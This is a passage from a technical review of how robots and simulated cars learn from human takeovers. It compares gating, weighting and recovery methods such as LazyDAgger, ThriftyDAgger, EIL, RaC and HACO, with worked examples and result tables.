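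The expert in these tests was a program that knew the exact position of every nearby car and could take over within a thirtieth of a second. A person who is doing something else needs time to look up and understand what is happening. Zhang and Cho did one extra run in which the safety policy predicted a deviation one second ahead, and the results were similar, but one second is still very little warning for a person.

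### One threshold or two

SafeDAgger uses the same prediction to decide when the expert takes over and when they hand back control. If the prediction hovers around the threshold, control can pass back and forth. Hoque and colleagues designed LazyDAgger to prevent this by using two thresholds, a high one for taking over and a low one for handing back. The range between them is called a hysteresis band. A thermostat similarly turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20.

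Suppose the learner's doubt over seven steps is 0.2, 0.6, 0.75, 0.65, 0.72, 0.5 and 0.25.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| One threshold, 0.7 | learner | learner | human | learner | human | learner | learner |
| Take over at 0.7, hand back at 0.3 | learner | learner | human | human | human | human | learner |

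With one threshold, the human takes over twice, for a single step each time. With two, the human takes over once and stays in control for four steps, because the doubt does not fall below 0.3 until step 7. (In a real run, the human's actions would also change the later doubt values.)

Which is better depends on how long it takes to change over. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the human as

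$$B = L\,C + D,$$

where $C$ is the number of switches in either direction, $L$ is the time each switch takes, and $D$ is the number of steps the human performs. In the example, the burden is $4L + 2$ with one threshold and $2L + 4$ with two. If each switch takes as long as five steps, the totals are 22 and 14. If a switch takes half a step, they are 4 and 5, and the single threshold is slightly better.

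LazyDAgger, like SafeDAgger, decides when to call the human by predicting the gap between the learner's action and the human's. Once the human is in control, the computer can measure that gap directly, so it uses the measured gap to decide when to hand back control. LazyDAgger also adds small random disturbances to the human's commands during training, as DART does, so that each takeover covers a wider range of situations.

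In tests on three simulated moving figures, with a trained network as the expert, LazyDAgger switched control between learner and expert 46 to 79 per cent less often than SafeDAgger. On one figure, its total burden on the expert was lower regardless of how long a switch took. On the other two, it was lower only if a switch took longer than 4.3 steps in one case and 7.6 in the other.

### Novelty, risk and a budget for interruptions

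A gap between the learner's action and the human's doesn't always mean danger. A gripper crossing empty space can safely take many paths, while one closing on a cup may miss because of a tiny error. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore calls the human for either of two other reasons. The situation may be novel, which it measures by the disagreement within an ensemble, much as HG-DAgger measures doubt, or it may be familiar but risky because the learner often fails from there.

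To estimate risk, they train a network $\hat Q$ to predict the learner's chance of finishing the task:

$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - \hat Q(s,a).$$

The prediction discounts later success by a factor $\gamma$ per step, so a success that is certain but $k$ steps away has a value of $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a learner that is certain to succeed in 50 steps still has a risk of about 0.39. The measure therefore depends on both the chance of failure and the number of steps left.

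The human hands back control only when the gap between the human's action and the learner's is small and the risk is below a second, lower threshold. Four thresholds would be hard to tune by hand, so the user chooses a budget, the fraction of steps at which the learner may ask for help. With a budget of 1 per cent, the software sets the novelty threshold so that 1 per cent of all the situations the learner has visited exceed it. It sets the takeover threshold for risk in the same way, and the hand-back threshold at the median risk.

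In a simulated task where a robot picks up a ring and threads it over a cylinder, novelty triggered a switch at 1.15 per cent of steps and risk at 0.79 per cent. Each rate is close to the budget, but together they are nearly twice it. The budget also limits only the number of requests, not how long the human then has to control the robot.

| Method | Success alone after training | Human actions per successful training episode | Success with human help |
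|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24 of 100 | none | not tested |
| SafeDAgger | 24 of 100 | 19.8 | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 of 100 | 13.2 | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 of 100 | 20.3 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 of 100 | 43.6 | 20 of 20 |

ThriftyDAgger's policy was the best at acting without human help, but it learned from more than twice as many human actions as HG-DAgger's. The number of human actions can't be the whole explanation, because a version of ThriftyDAgger without the novelty test used 35.1 per episode and succeeded only 49 times in 100.

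Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once. With the three machine-gated methods, participants played a card-matching game until a robot asked for help. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots continuously and had no game. The robots completed 9.2 tasks on average with ThriftyDAgger, 5.1 with LazyDAgger, 5.1 with HG-DAgger and 3.0 with SafeDAgger. This is good evidence that people struggle to watch three robots and that a well-designed gate can do better. It is weaker evidence about one person watching one robot. In a cable-laying task with a single surgical robot, the final policies succeeded in 12 of 15 runs with ThriftyDAgger and 10 of 15 with HG-DAgger, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

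### Taking over before the mistake

A human watching the robot usually sees a mistake only once it has begun. Action chunks make this worse, because part of a bad chunk may be over before its effects are visible. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PHIL (Proactive Human-in-the-Loop), a method that gives the operator a preview of the robot's motion. An earlier method, PPL, also previewed predicted paths, but it was tested only on simulated driving and robot tasks.

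In PHIL, the operator wears a headset that shows the robot's planned movement overlaid on the real workspace. Two coloured trails mark where the tips of the gripper will go and whether it will open or close. Each plan covers 1.5 seconds, and the policy makes a new one every half-second. The robot therefore carries out only the first third of each plan, and the rest may change.

If the planned motion looks wrong, the operator holds down a trigger and moves the arm with a hand controller. The policy keeps planning during the takeover, and the headset shows its plans. When a plan looks acceptable, the operator releases the trigger and the robot continues on its own. This is still human gating, with a real override. The display also makes it easier to hand back control, since the operator no longer has to guess what the robot will do.

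Policies that had copied early takeovers made fewer unnecessary recoveries, meaning recovery-like movements when nothing had gone wrong. Jiang and colleagues counted 21 in 120 successful runs, compared with 214 in the same number of successful runs by policies that had copied ordinary takeovers.

However, an operator who prevents every mistake never shows the robot how to recover from one. The table gives success rates, each over 25 runs, for policies that copied the operator's actions. Each policy trained on five episodes with takeovers, and the mixed set combined two early episodes with three ordinary ones.

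| Task | Ordinary takeovers | Early takeovers | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a banana | 56% | 56% | 60% |
| Fold a towel | 48% | 40% | 52% |
| Put a carrot in a pot | 24% | 28% | 36% |
| Put a lemon in a drawer | 20% | 36% | 60% |

Early takeovers alone had no consistent advantage. The mixed set did best on every task, as one would expect if robots need both clean examples and some examples of recovery, but most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The result also depends on the training method. When Jiang and colleagues trained policies to prefer the operator's actions to the plans the operator had rejected, early takeovers did best and the mixed set did worst on all four tasks.

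### Trying a partial skill

A partial skill is an ability that covers only some steps of a task, or works only some of the time. Suppose a robot can find a cup 90 per cent of the time, wash it 20 per cent of the time and put it away 90 per cent of the time. Working alone, it completes all three steps in about 16 per cent of runs. It reaches the last step in only 18 per cent, so it rarely gets to put the cup away, even though it usually can. If a human always takes over for the washing, the team succeeds in 81 per cent of runs and the robot attempts the last step in 90 per cent.

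In LazyDAgger's test on a real robot, the robot had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align its corners precisely and fold it into a triangle. A policy cloned from 20 demonstrations smoothed the cloth in 6 of 10 trials but never aligned it. Because the policy never reached the folding step, the test could not show whether it could fold the cloth.

Hoque and colleagues then let a human help the same policy, without further training. With LazyDAgger's gating rule, all ten trials got through smoothing and alignment, and eight ended with a good fold. The human performed 43 actions in total and the robot 47. With SafeDAgger's rule, only two of ten trials succeeded, because the robot often took back control before the difficult part was over. Control switched 53 times in those trials, compared with 21 under LazyDAgger. Longer takeovers don't always help, though. In the ring task, LazyDAgger succeeded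 less often than SafeDAgger when a human was available.

Handovers also show engineers roughly where the robot's skill ends. If the human nearly always takes over at the alignment stage, the robot needs more training on that stage. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the gating rule. A cautious human may take over from a robot that would have managed, and a strict hand-back threshold can make the difficult part look longer than it is. In the seven-step example, the human still has control at step 6, when the doubt has already fallen to 0.5.

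A machine gate can also fail to hand over control when the robot needs help. In both of LazyDAgger's failures with the cloth, the robot kept control even though its action was very different from the human's. Under pure machine gating, a person who noticed this could not have stepped in.

### Returning control when unsure

*SARI* (Shared Autonomy across Repeated Interaction), by Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, applies the same idea to robot arms for people with disabilities. A person guides the arm with a joystick, for instance to open a fridge. The first few times, the person has to do everything. As the arm collects recordings of the task, it begins to take over the parts it recognises.

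SARI has three components:

- A recogniser turns the person's recent joystick commands into an estimate of the task they have in mind. It does not use the robot's own actions as evidence, so the robot can't convince itself that its guess was right.
- A policy predicts the person's next command from the current position and the estimated task.
- A discriminator, a network that tells familiar behaviour from unfamiliar, sets the robot's share of control. It trains on real recordings and on distorted copies of them, which stand in for unfamiliar behaviour.

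The arm then blends the two commands. The robot's share rises when the latest position and joystick command resemble past recordings, and falls towards zero when they don't, returning control to the person. The software sets the shares, but the person can reduce the robot's share with an unfamiliar push on the joystick, which lowers the robot's confidence. This works like an override only when the discriminator classifies the push as unfamiliar.

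In one test, a simulated person taught the arm to open a drawer in five demonstrations, then tried to reach for a cup, which the arm had never done. The two movements began similarly, which gave SARI a partial skill for the new task. It carried out part of the shared beginning and returned control when the movements diverged, so the new task often took less effort than it would have without help.

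A robot that does not return control can be worse than no help. In a study with ten people, Jonnavittula and colleagues compared SARI with an older method that assumes the person's goal is on a fixed list of objects. In one run with the older method, the person tried to open a drawer that was not on the list. The robot inferred that the goal was a notepad next to the drawer and kept pushing towards it, and the arm got stuck between the person's commands and the robot's.

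A cap on the robot's share limits the damage but does not prevent it. Suppose each side pushes in proportion to the distance from its own goal. The arm then stops between the two goals, at a distance from the person's goal of

$$(\text{robot's share}) \times (\text{distance between the goals}).$$

In another study of ten people, Jonnavittula and colleagues capped the robot's share of control at 60 per cent. With goals 50 centimetres apart, a robot that was confident in the wrong goal could still hold the arm 30 centimetres from where the person wanted it. On unfamiliar tasks, a rival method, CASA, kept its share close to the cap, and participants took longer than they did without assistance. SARI's confidence was significantly lower on those tasks, and nine of the ten participants preferred SARI.

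SARI has the most trouble with new tasks that closely resemble old ones. In a simplified model where the robot moves along a single line and commands are fairly noisy, the predicted error peaks at about 12 centimetres, when the old and new goals are 1.4 metres apart. At 5 metres, the robot can easily tell the goals apart, and the predicted error falls to about a millimetre.

The number of skills matters too. In simulation, SARI learned to reach for 20 separate places without losing accuracy. But its performance gradually declined as it learned eight kitchen skills, including opening a drawer, pushing a bowl and stabbing a piece of fruit. Different skills can pass through the same positions, where the robot may recognise the situation but fail to identify which skill the person wants.

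## What the learner is taught by an override

Suppose a car drives itself well for 40 seconds and then drifts towards the verge. The person in the driver's seat takes the wheel, steers back to the middle of the lane and lets go. HG-DAgger would store only the person's steering, but the rest of the run is informative too. The 40 seconds without intervention suggest that the car was driving acceptably, and the timing of the takeover suggests that it had just done something wrong.

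### Copying the human's actions

A learner can improve more by copying what the human did during a takeover than by copying another full demonstration. Ingelhag, Munkeby and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* with a robot arm that scoops rice from one bowl into another. They trained a first policy on 20 full demonstrations and let it run while an operator stood by. If the arm was about to spill rice, for example, the operator pressed a trigger on a hand controller, guided the rice into the bowl and released the trigger. The researchers then added the takeovers to the training data. The table shows how much rice each policy moved in 45 seconds, averaged over ten trials.

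| Training data | Recorded time | Rice moved |
|---|---|---|
| 20 full demonstrations | 272 s | 4.0 g |
| 40 full demonstrations | 574 s | 19.8 g |
| 20 full demonstrations, 20 takeovers | 378 s | 35.4 g |
| 60 full demonstrations | 869 s | 41.0 g |
| 20 full demonstrations, 40 takeovers | 466 s | 49.2 g |

With 40 recordings, the advantage of takeovers is probably too large to be due to chance. With 60, it is small compared with the variation between trials, but the set with takeovers contains only about half as much recorded time. Recorded time excludes the minutes the operator spent watching the robot.

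The computer also kept a rolling buffer of recent camera images and arm positions and added it to the start of each takeover recording, so the recordings show how the trouble developed. Ingelhag and colleagues did not test the method without this buffer, so its contribution is unknown.

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, argue that discarding the robot's own actions, as HG-DAgger does, can backfire. A policy that trains without its own earlier actions may change so much that it starts making new mistakes, in situations where nobody has yet taken over. But if the robot's actions stay in the data, they can swamp the human's. Their method, IWR (Intervention Weighted Regression), keeps both and draws equal numbers of each during training:

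$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(\text{average loss on human steps}\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(\text{average loss on robot steps}\big)$$

If the human controlled 1,000 of 10,000 recorded steps, each human step counts nine times as much as each robot step.

Mandlekar and colleagues designed IWR for tasks with bottlenecks, stages where only a precise sequence of movements will work, such as pushing a pod into a coffee machine. People tend to take over when the robot struggles to enter a bottleneck and hand back control once the robot is through, so the extra weight falls on the most delicate part of the task. In two simulated tasks, inserting a rod into a hole and making coffee, policies trained with IWR beat policies trained on the same amount of full demonstrations. IWR also did better than other ways of learning from the same takeovers.

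*Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) applied a similar weighting to robots already at work. In its system, Sirius, a person steps in when necessary to get the job done, while the computer keeps training and installing new policies. The paper leaves the burden of constant monitoring to future work.

A weakness of IWR is that the robot steps it copies include the last few before each takeover, and those steps probably prompted the human to intervene.

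### The moment of takeover

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, use the last few steps before an override as examples of what not to do. They assume the human has a standard of "good enough" driving. As long as the car meets it, the human does not intervene, even if they would have driven differently. When the car falls below it, the human takes over and drives until the car is back in an acceptable situation.

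Expert Intervention Learning, or EIL, trains a function $Q_\theta(s,a)$ that gives each action in each situation a cost. The car picks the action with the lowest cost. Training tries to meet three conditions, where $B$ is a threshold between good and bad:

- An action that the human let pass should cost no more than $B$.
- An action just before a takeover should cost more than $B$.
- During a takeover, the human's action should cost less than any alternative.

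Each condition has a loss that is zero when the condition holds comfortably and grows with the size of the violation:

$$\ell_{\text{passed}} = \max(0,\,Q_\theta - B), \qquad \ell_{\text{before}} = \max(0,\,B - Q_\theta),$$

$$\ell_{\text{human}} = \sum_{a'} \max\big(0,\; Q_\theta(s,a^{H}) - Q_\theta(s,a')\big).$$

Suppose $B$ is 0. If the human does not take over, an action with a cost of −2 adds nothing to the loss, while one with a cost of 0.5 adds 0.5. The absence of a takeover is therefore a weak form of approval, because the car learns that its action was acceptable but remains free to choose a better one. IWR, by contrast, trains the policy to repeat the action.

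Someone has to decide how many of the steps before a takeover count as bad. Spencer and colleagues chose 15, or about 3 metres of driving, because their car planned 15 steps ahead. On another machine, the human's reaction time might matter more to this choice.

Their guarantee follows the one for DAgger. If the costs have a convenient mathematical shape, then after $N$ rounds at least one of the policies satisfies

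$$\text{average loss in its own runs} \;\le\; \varepsilon_N + \gamma_N,$$

where $\varepsilon_N$ is the average loss of the best single policy over all rounds, and $\gamma_N$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$. A version of this result holds even if the human's only control is a stop button, because the timing alone separates good actions from bad ones. Copying only the human's actions gives a weaker guarantee. A policy can reproduce the recoveries perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the need for them.

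Spencer and colleagues tested the idea on a one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp right turn. The table shows how much data each method needed before the car reliably avoided collisions, and how jerky the final policy's steering was.

| Driver | Steps driven by the human | All steps | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Not achieved after 1,680 | Not achieved after 1,680 | 0.0090 |
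| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human | – | – | 0.0114 |

On the real car, HG-DAgger stopped colliding after less data than EIL, but it weaved from side to side. Its training data consisted mostly of jerky recoveries, so it drove as if it were always recovering. EIL needed less data than HG-DAgger in simulation, but the test on the real car supports only the claim that EIL drives more smoothly.

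The timing of an override is informative only if the human is consistent. Spencer and colleagues varied how strict a simulated supervisor was, and moderate strictness worked best. A strict supervisor kept the car out of the varied situations it could have learned from, and a lenient one gave it little feedback. In their racing-game experiment, the supervisor often gave very different scores to similar-looking situations, and EIL and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first, then stopped improving.

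### Predicting when the human will step in

EIL treats a takeover as a sharp line between good and bad behavior. But a person may tolerate a clumsy movement near a plastic jar and step in if the jar is glass. They may also step in before the robot has made a mistake, because they expect one. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) models the decision to step in and trains the policy through that model.

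In their model, the human compares the action they would take with the action they expect from the robot. Let $\pi_H$ be the human's own policy and $\hat\pi$ the policy they believe the robot has. The probability of a takeover in situation $s$ is

$$P(\text{takeover} \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_H}\Big[\Phi\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat\pi}\big[\ln \pi_H(a \mid s) - \ln \pi_H(a' \mid s)\big] - c\Big)\Big].$$

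The function $\Phi$ turns any number into a probability, which is 50 per cent at zero and approaches 100 per cent for large positive numbers. The constant $c$ represents the effort of taking over. USC RASC, a robotics centre at the University of Southern California, explains in its account of the method that if stepping in is physically or mentally demanding, $c$ is high and people only do it when the difference is extreme.

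Suppose a car can brake or continue, and the human would brake 90 per cent of the time. With $c$ at 1, the formula gives an 81 per cent chance of a takeover if the human expects the car to continue, and 14 per cent if they expect it to brake. With $c$ at 2, the first figure falls to 52 per cent, so the absence of a takeover is weaker evidence of how well the car is driving.

Neither $\pi_H$ nor $\hat\pi$ is known, so the computer trains a neural network for each. The network for $\pi_H$ is also the robot's new policy. Half of the loss measures how well the model predicts whether the human took over at each step, and the other half measures how well the policy predicts what the human did. Every step therefore trains the policy, including those where the human did nothing.

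On a real robot that had to push an eight-sided block through a matching hole, MILE's policy reached 80 per cent success after four rounds of three runs each. HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius improved little on the same task. MILE also did best or tied for best on four simulated tasks. But the simulated humans in those tasks decided when to take over using MILE's own model, which gave it an advantage.

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model on ten people, who had control about 30 to 40 per cent of the time. It predicted their takeovers better than either a plain neural network or always guessing that nobody would step in. But it uses only information from the current moment, whereas people often wait to see whether the robot will correct itself. It also assumes that people have an accurate idea of what the robot will do.

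### Extending one takeover to later situations

A person who steps in early prevents the mistake, so the robot never reaches the situations that would have followed. PPL, the preview method mentioned earlier, creates training examples for those situations anyway (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025, *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*). At each decision, software predicts where the robot would go if it kept repeating its current action $a^R$. The human sees this path and, if it leads to trouble, takes over with a different action $a^H$.

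The computer then assumes that the human would also have preferred $a^H$ to $a^R$ in the next $L$ predicted situations. Each one becomes a training example with a preferred and a rejected action, and the loss for each example is

$$\ell_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(a^{H} \mid \tilde s) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(a^{R} \mid \tilde s)\big).$$

Here $\tilde s$ is a predicted situation, $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the preference counts. If $\beta$ is 1 and the policy gives the human's action a probability of 0.2 and the rejected action 0.6, the loss is about 1.39. If training reverses those probabilities, the loss falls to about 0.29. PPL adds to this loss the ordinary cloning loss on the human's actual driving.

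$L$ must be large enough for the examples to reach the dangerous part of the predicted path, but if it is too large, they teach the wrong action, because a gentle turn that would avoid an obstacle now may be useless two seconds later. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on the policy's shortfall that reflects both problems. One term measures how far the situations in the examples differ from those the robot visits, and another measures how far the assumed preferences differ from what the human would have done.

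In simulated driving and robot tasks, Cai and colleagues found that PPL learned about twice as efficiently as earlier methods of learning from takeovers. This kind of training may explain why early takeovers did best when Jiang and colleagues trained policies on preferences.

### Inferring a rule from a takeover

All these methods attach the lesson to particular situations. A person watching someone else take over would often draw a more general conclusion, such as "keep the mug upright when putting it on the plate". Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, have the operator describe each correction in words. A vision-language model uses the description, the camera images and the recorded movements to write a short program that applies the same rule elsewhere:

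$$\text{cost} = \text{gate} \times (\text{correction} + \lambda \times \text{task progress})$$

The gate is 1 when the rule applies and 0 otherwise, the correction term penalises the fault, and the last term discourages actions that delay the task. In the mug example, the gate could become 1 as the robot lowers the mug, and the correction term could rise as the mug tilts. The threshold comes from the moments just before a takeover, which show how bad the situation was when the human stepped in. The computer also checks that the human's own movements score better. The policy stays the same, but from then on, whenever the score passes the threshold, the robot considers several action chunks, predicts the result of each and carries out the one with the lowest cost.

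In a simulated task with a coffee mug, this method reached 84 per cent success with eight corrections. A policy trained to copy at least as many takeovers reached 28 per cent. Across three simulated tasks, copying helped when the robot started from the same positions as in the corrections, but not when the objects or the scene changed.

The comparison isn't quite even, because the rules also drew on the operator's verbal descriptions, and in simulation the robot could use the simulator's physics to predict what each action would do. On real robots, without the simulator's predictions, the method raised average progress through the task from 35 to 61 per cent.

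### RaC: go back, then try again

Hu and colleagues leave the training objective alone and change what the human does during a takeover. In their method, RaC, operators follow two rules:

1. Take the robot back to a familiar situation, then complete the current step of the task.
2. End the run as soon as the takeover is over.

Going back undoes progress, so a method that treats takeovers as demonstrations of the best way forward would leave it out. Hu and colleagues argue that going back is easier to learn than the step itself. To hang up a shirt, for instance, a robot has to push a hanger precisely into the collar. Backing away needs much less precision, because the robot could hold the hanger in many places above the shirt before trying again. From any of these, the policy can also use what it learned from the original demonstrations.

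The second rule concerns the rest of the task. If a human rescues the robot at step three, the robot may begin step four in a position it would never have reached alone. Practice from that position might not help much, and it takes time the operator could spend on step three.

The operator controls the arms with virtual-reality hand controllers. While the operator holds down the button on the side of a controller, the arm follows their hand, and when they let go, the policy has control again. The computer uses only the hand's movement since the button went down, so the operator doesn't first have to match their hand to the arm's position. A heat map on the camera view shows where the grippers went in the original demonstrations, which helps the operator find a familiar position.

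Training starts with full demonstrations. Each later round adds a fixed amount of human data from takeovers, plus any runs the robot completed alone. When a run includes a takeover, the training data excludes the robot's part. Ordinary behaviour cloning then trains the policy on this data, with no extra weight for takeovers.

#### Results on real robots

Hu and colleagues tested RaC on three tasks with a real two-armed robot: hanging a shirt, sealing a lid on a container, and packing a burger into a takeaway box. They ran each policy 60 times. For the shirt task, those trials covered five shirts, three orientations and four hanger positions. A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed every step.

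On the shirt task, HG-DAgger-style collection did better than the same amount of full demonstrations on the same robot. Operators using it could simply push the task forward, and the run then continued. RaC did better still, and was at least twice as data-efficient as full demonstrations.

The best-known result compares RaC with ALOHA Unleashed, an earlier system from another laboratory. RaC hung the shirt in 78.3 per cent of runs after training on 5 hours of data, while ALOHA Unleashed reached 75 per cent with about 89 hours of demonstrations. Hu and colleagues estimated the 89 hours by allowing one minute for each of 5,345 demonstrations. The estimate leaves out another 3,313 demonstrations of a messier version of the task, which ALOHA Unleashed also trained on.

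This comparison shows that a robot can reach roughly that level of success with far less data than the earlier system used. It doesn't show that RaC is more reliable, since 47 successes in 60 runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 66 to 87 per cent. It also doesn't show how much of the reduction in data came from recovery data, because the two systems used different robots, operators and neural networks. The comparison on a single robot is better evidence of that, and the advantage there was at least twofold, not eighteenfold. RaC's data total also excludes runs that the robot completed alone, although an operator had to watch them.

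#### Testing the two rules

Hu and colleagues tested the rules separately on a simulated assembly task, running each policy 100 times. With both rules, the takeovers contained one to two frames of correction for every frame of recovery. Without the first rule, correction heavily outweighed recovery, and the share of recovery fell sharply in later rounds.

To test the second rule, they dropped the first rule and compared runs that ended after the takeover with runs that continued. Success improved faster with data from the runs that ended. This supports the idea that practice from positions the human created is less useful, although saved operator time could also explain some of the difference.

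Neither test shows which ratio of recovery to correction is best. Finding out would require training policies on the same amount of takeover data while varying that ratio.

### The arithmetic of retrying

A short calculation shows why going back could matter so much. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt at a step succeeds, and $r$ the chance that the robot can recover from a failed attempt and try again. If attempts are independent and there is no time limit, the chance $S$ that the robot eventually completes the step satisfies

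$$S = p + (1-p)\,r\,S, \qquad\text{so}\qquad S = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)\,r}.$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $r = 0.9$, $S$ is $0.6/0.64$, or about 94 per cent. The table shows how $S$ changes with the chance of recovery.

| Chance of recovering from a failed attempt | Completes one step | Completes five steps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 8% |
| 50% | 75% | 24% |
| 90% | 94% | 72% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

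Over five steps, a 90 per cent chance of recovery raises success from 8 to 72 per cent, although the robot is no better at any single attempt. Without recovery, it would need a 94 per cent success rate at each step to do as well. With recovery, it makes an average of only about 1.6 attempts per step.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose that at each step the robot is equally likely to meet an easy case, where each attempt has a 90 per cent chance of success, or a hard case, where each has a 30 per cent chance. First attempts still succeed 60 per cent of the time on average, but success over five steps falls from 72 to 59 per cent. If the robot always succeeds in 60 per cent of cases and never in the rest, retrying doesn't help at all. Liu and colleagues observed models repeating the action that had just failed, which is close to that extreme. A time limit that allows at most one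 retry per step also reduces success over five steps, to 36 per cent with independent attempts.

Hu and colleagues' results fit this reasoning. Policies from later rounds of RaC made more recoveries in their successful runs and also succeeded more often, with a strong linear relationship between the two. The paper compares this to language models that answer better when they reason for longer. But this is a correlation, and the later policies had also trained on more data of every kind, so they may have succeeded more often because they performed each step better. The recovery count also leaves out failed runs, in which a policy may have recovered several times without finishing. A direct test would compare one policy's success rate when it may retry with its success rate when each run ends at the first failed attempt.

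Retrying also takes time. In the simulated task, successful runs were longest with RaC and typically shortest with policies trained only on full demonstrations. In one unusually long run, a policy trained on full demonstrations kept pressing the parts together with excessive force until they fitted, without ever backing away.

### Which part of a recovery to copy

A takeover can be long, and some of it may not be worth copying. The operator may take a detour, miss a second time or carry on through steps that the robot could already do. Zhang (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision*, proposes a way to decide where a recovery should start, where it should end and which of its actions to keep. The teacher is an AI agent that controls a simulated robot, but the same decisions arise when a person takes over. The procedure has five steps:

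1. An AI model reviews a failed run and picks a moment when the problem was already visible but a correction was still possible.
2. The simulator returns to that moment, and the agent controls the robot until it has fixed the problem, for example by getting a firm grip on a cup.
3. The original policy continues from there. It has up to 60 actions to make progress, and the progress has to last for another 10.
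4. If the policy fails this test, the simulator returns to the point where the agent stopped, and the agent carries on for longer.
5. Once the policy passes, an evaluator grades each of the agent's actions from 0 for harmful to 1 for effective. Training uses only unbroken stretches of at least five actions that score 0.75 or more.

The policy's ability therefore determines the length of the recovery. If the policy can carry the cup but not grasp it, the agent needs to demonstrate only the grasp.

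Recordings from unskilled demonstrators contain both mistakes and recoveries. To separate them, the evaluator scores each action based on the robot's situation at the time. Backing away after a poor approach can score well even though the approach scores badly, so training can keep the retreat and drop the approach.

Zhang tested the full procedure on π0, an earlier model in the same family as π0.7. The agent produced 27 usable recoveries containing 3,974 actions, and the grading kept about half of those actions. They made up 1.5 per cent of the actions the policy trained on. After equal amounts of further training, the policy trained with recoveries succeeded in 88 of 100 simulated scenes, compared with 78 for a policy that continued with the original demonstrations. The two policies had different outcomes in 26 scenes, and the one trained with recoveries succeeded in 18 of them. If the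 policies were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7.5 per cent of the time.

In an earlier experiment with a much smaller network, 26 recoveries raised the number of successful runs from 102 to 112 out of 130. That experiment used neither the extension in step 4 nor the grading. Both results suggest that a small amount of recovery data helps, but neither experiment included a comparison of selected stretches with complete recoveries, so it is still unknown whether the selection itself helps. Step 4 would be difficult on a real robot because someone would have to put the robot and every object back exactly where they were when the agent stopped.

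## Does human override make learning safer?

Human override could make learning safer in two senses. The learner might do less harm during training because a person stops it in time, or the finished policy might do less harm when it acts alone. Either can happen without the other. For example, a person who steers through every difficult bend will prevent crashes during training, but the car may still crash on its first trip alone.

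If training causes $H_{\text{train}}$ harms, and the finished policy then causes an average of $h$ harms per run over $N$ runs, the total is

$$H_{\text{train}} + N h.$$

A takeover reduces the first term directly, but it reduces $h$ only if the learner learns something useful from it. For a machine that makes thousands of runs, $h$ matters far more than the first term.

Success rates, including RaC's, measure neither term, since a robot can wash the cup and break a glass while doing it. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robot manipulation, warns against treating task success as evidence of safety.

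### Harm during training

Simulated driving provides the clearest figures. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) trained a car to reach a destination past traffic, cones and warning triangles. One person supervised each experiment and, when danger was near, pressed a paddle to take over with a real steering wheel. The car trained in 50 scenes, then drove alone in 50 others.

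Their method, HACO, trains the car to prefer the person's action to the one it replaced, and to need less help over time. They compared it with HG-DAgger, IWR, behaviour cloning and SAC, a standard reinforcement-learning method that here received a penalty for each collision.

| Method | Collisions during training | Collisions per test drive, alone | Test drives completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | – | 1.00 | 1% |
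| SAC | about 2,760 | 0.73 | 82% |
| HG-DAgger | 38 | 2.38 | 4% |
| IWR | 77 | 3.39 | 64% |
| HACO | 30 | 0.79 | 83% |
| Human driver | – | 0.16 | 98% |

SAC had about 92 times as many training collisions as HACO, but most of that gap comes from the length of training. SAC trained for a million steps and HACO for 30,000. Per 1,000 steps, SAC had 2.8 collisions and HACO had 1.0. This comparison probably favors SAC, because its average includes the later steps, when the car had already learned to avoid many collisions. HACO's training lasted about 50 minutes, so the car hit something roughly every 100 seconds even with a person at the wheel.

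In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan used the same simulator with less capable supervisors. They recruited college students who had little or no knowledge of the simulator, then added random delays to the controls and sped up the simulation at random. They don't say how many students took part.

In AGSA, a separate network decides when to call the person, who drives for a few steps. The person then judges whether the call was necessary and whether this takeover went better than the previous one. The learner learns only to avoid what it did just before each takeover, and never copies the person's driving. The table counts collisions and departures from the road, averaged over three runs per method. With PVP and RLIF, a person watched throughout and decided when to step in, while the failure detector imitated people's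 decisions to take over.

| Method | Steps needing human attention | Harms during training | Harms per test drive, alone | Test drives completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 30,000 | – | 2.17 | 7% |
| Failure detector | 9,400 | 66 | 1.92 | 0% |
| PVP | 20,000 | 64 | 6.05 | 17% |
| RLIF | 20,000 | 63 | 3.90 | 19% |
| AGSA | 7,900 | 51 | 5.78 | 40% |

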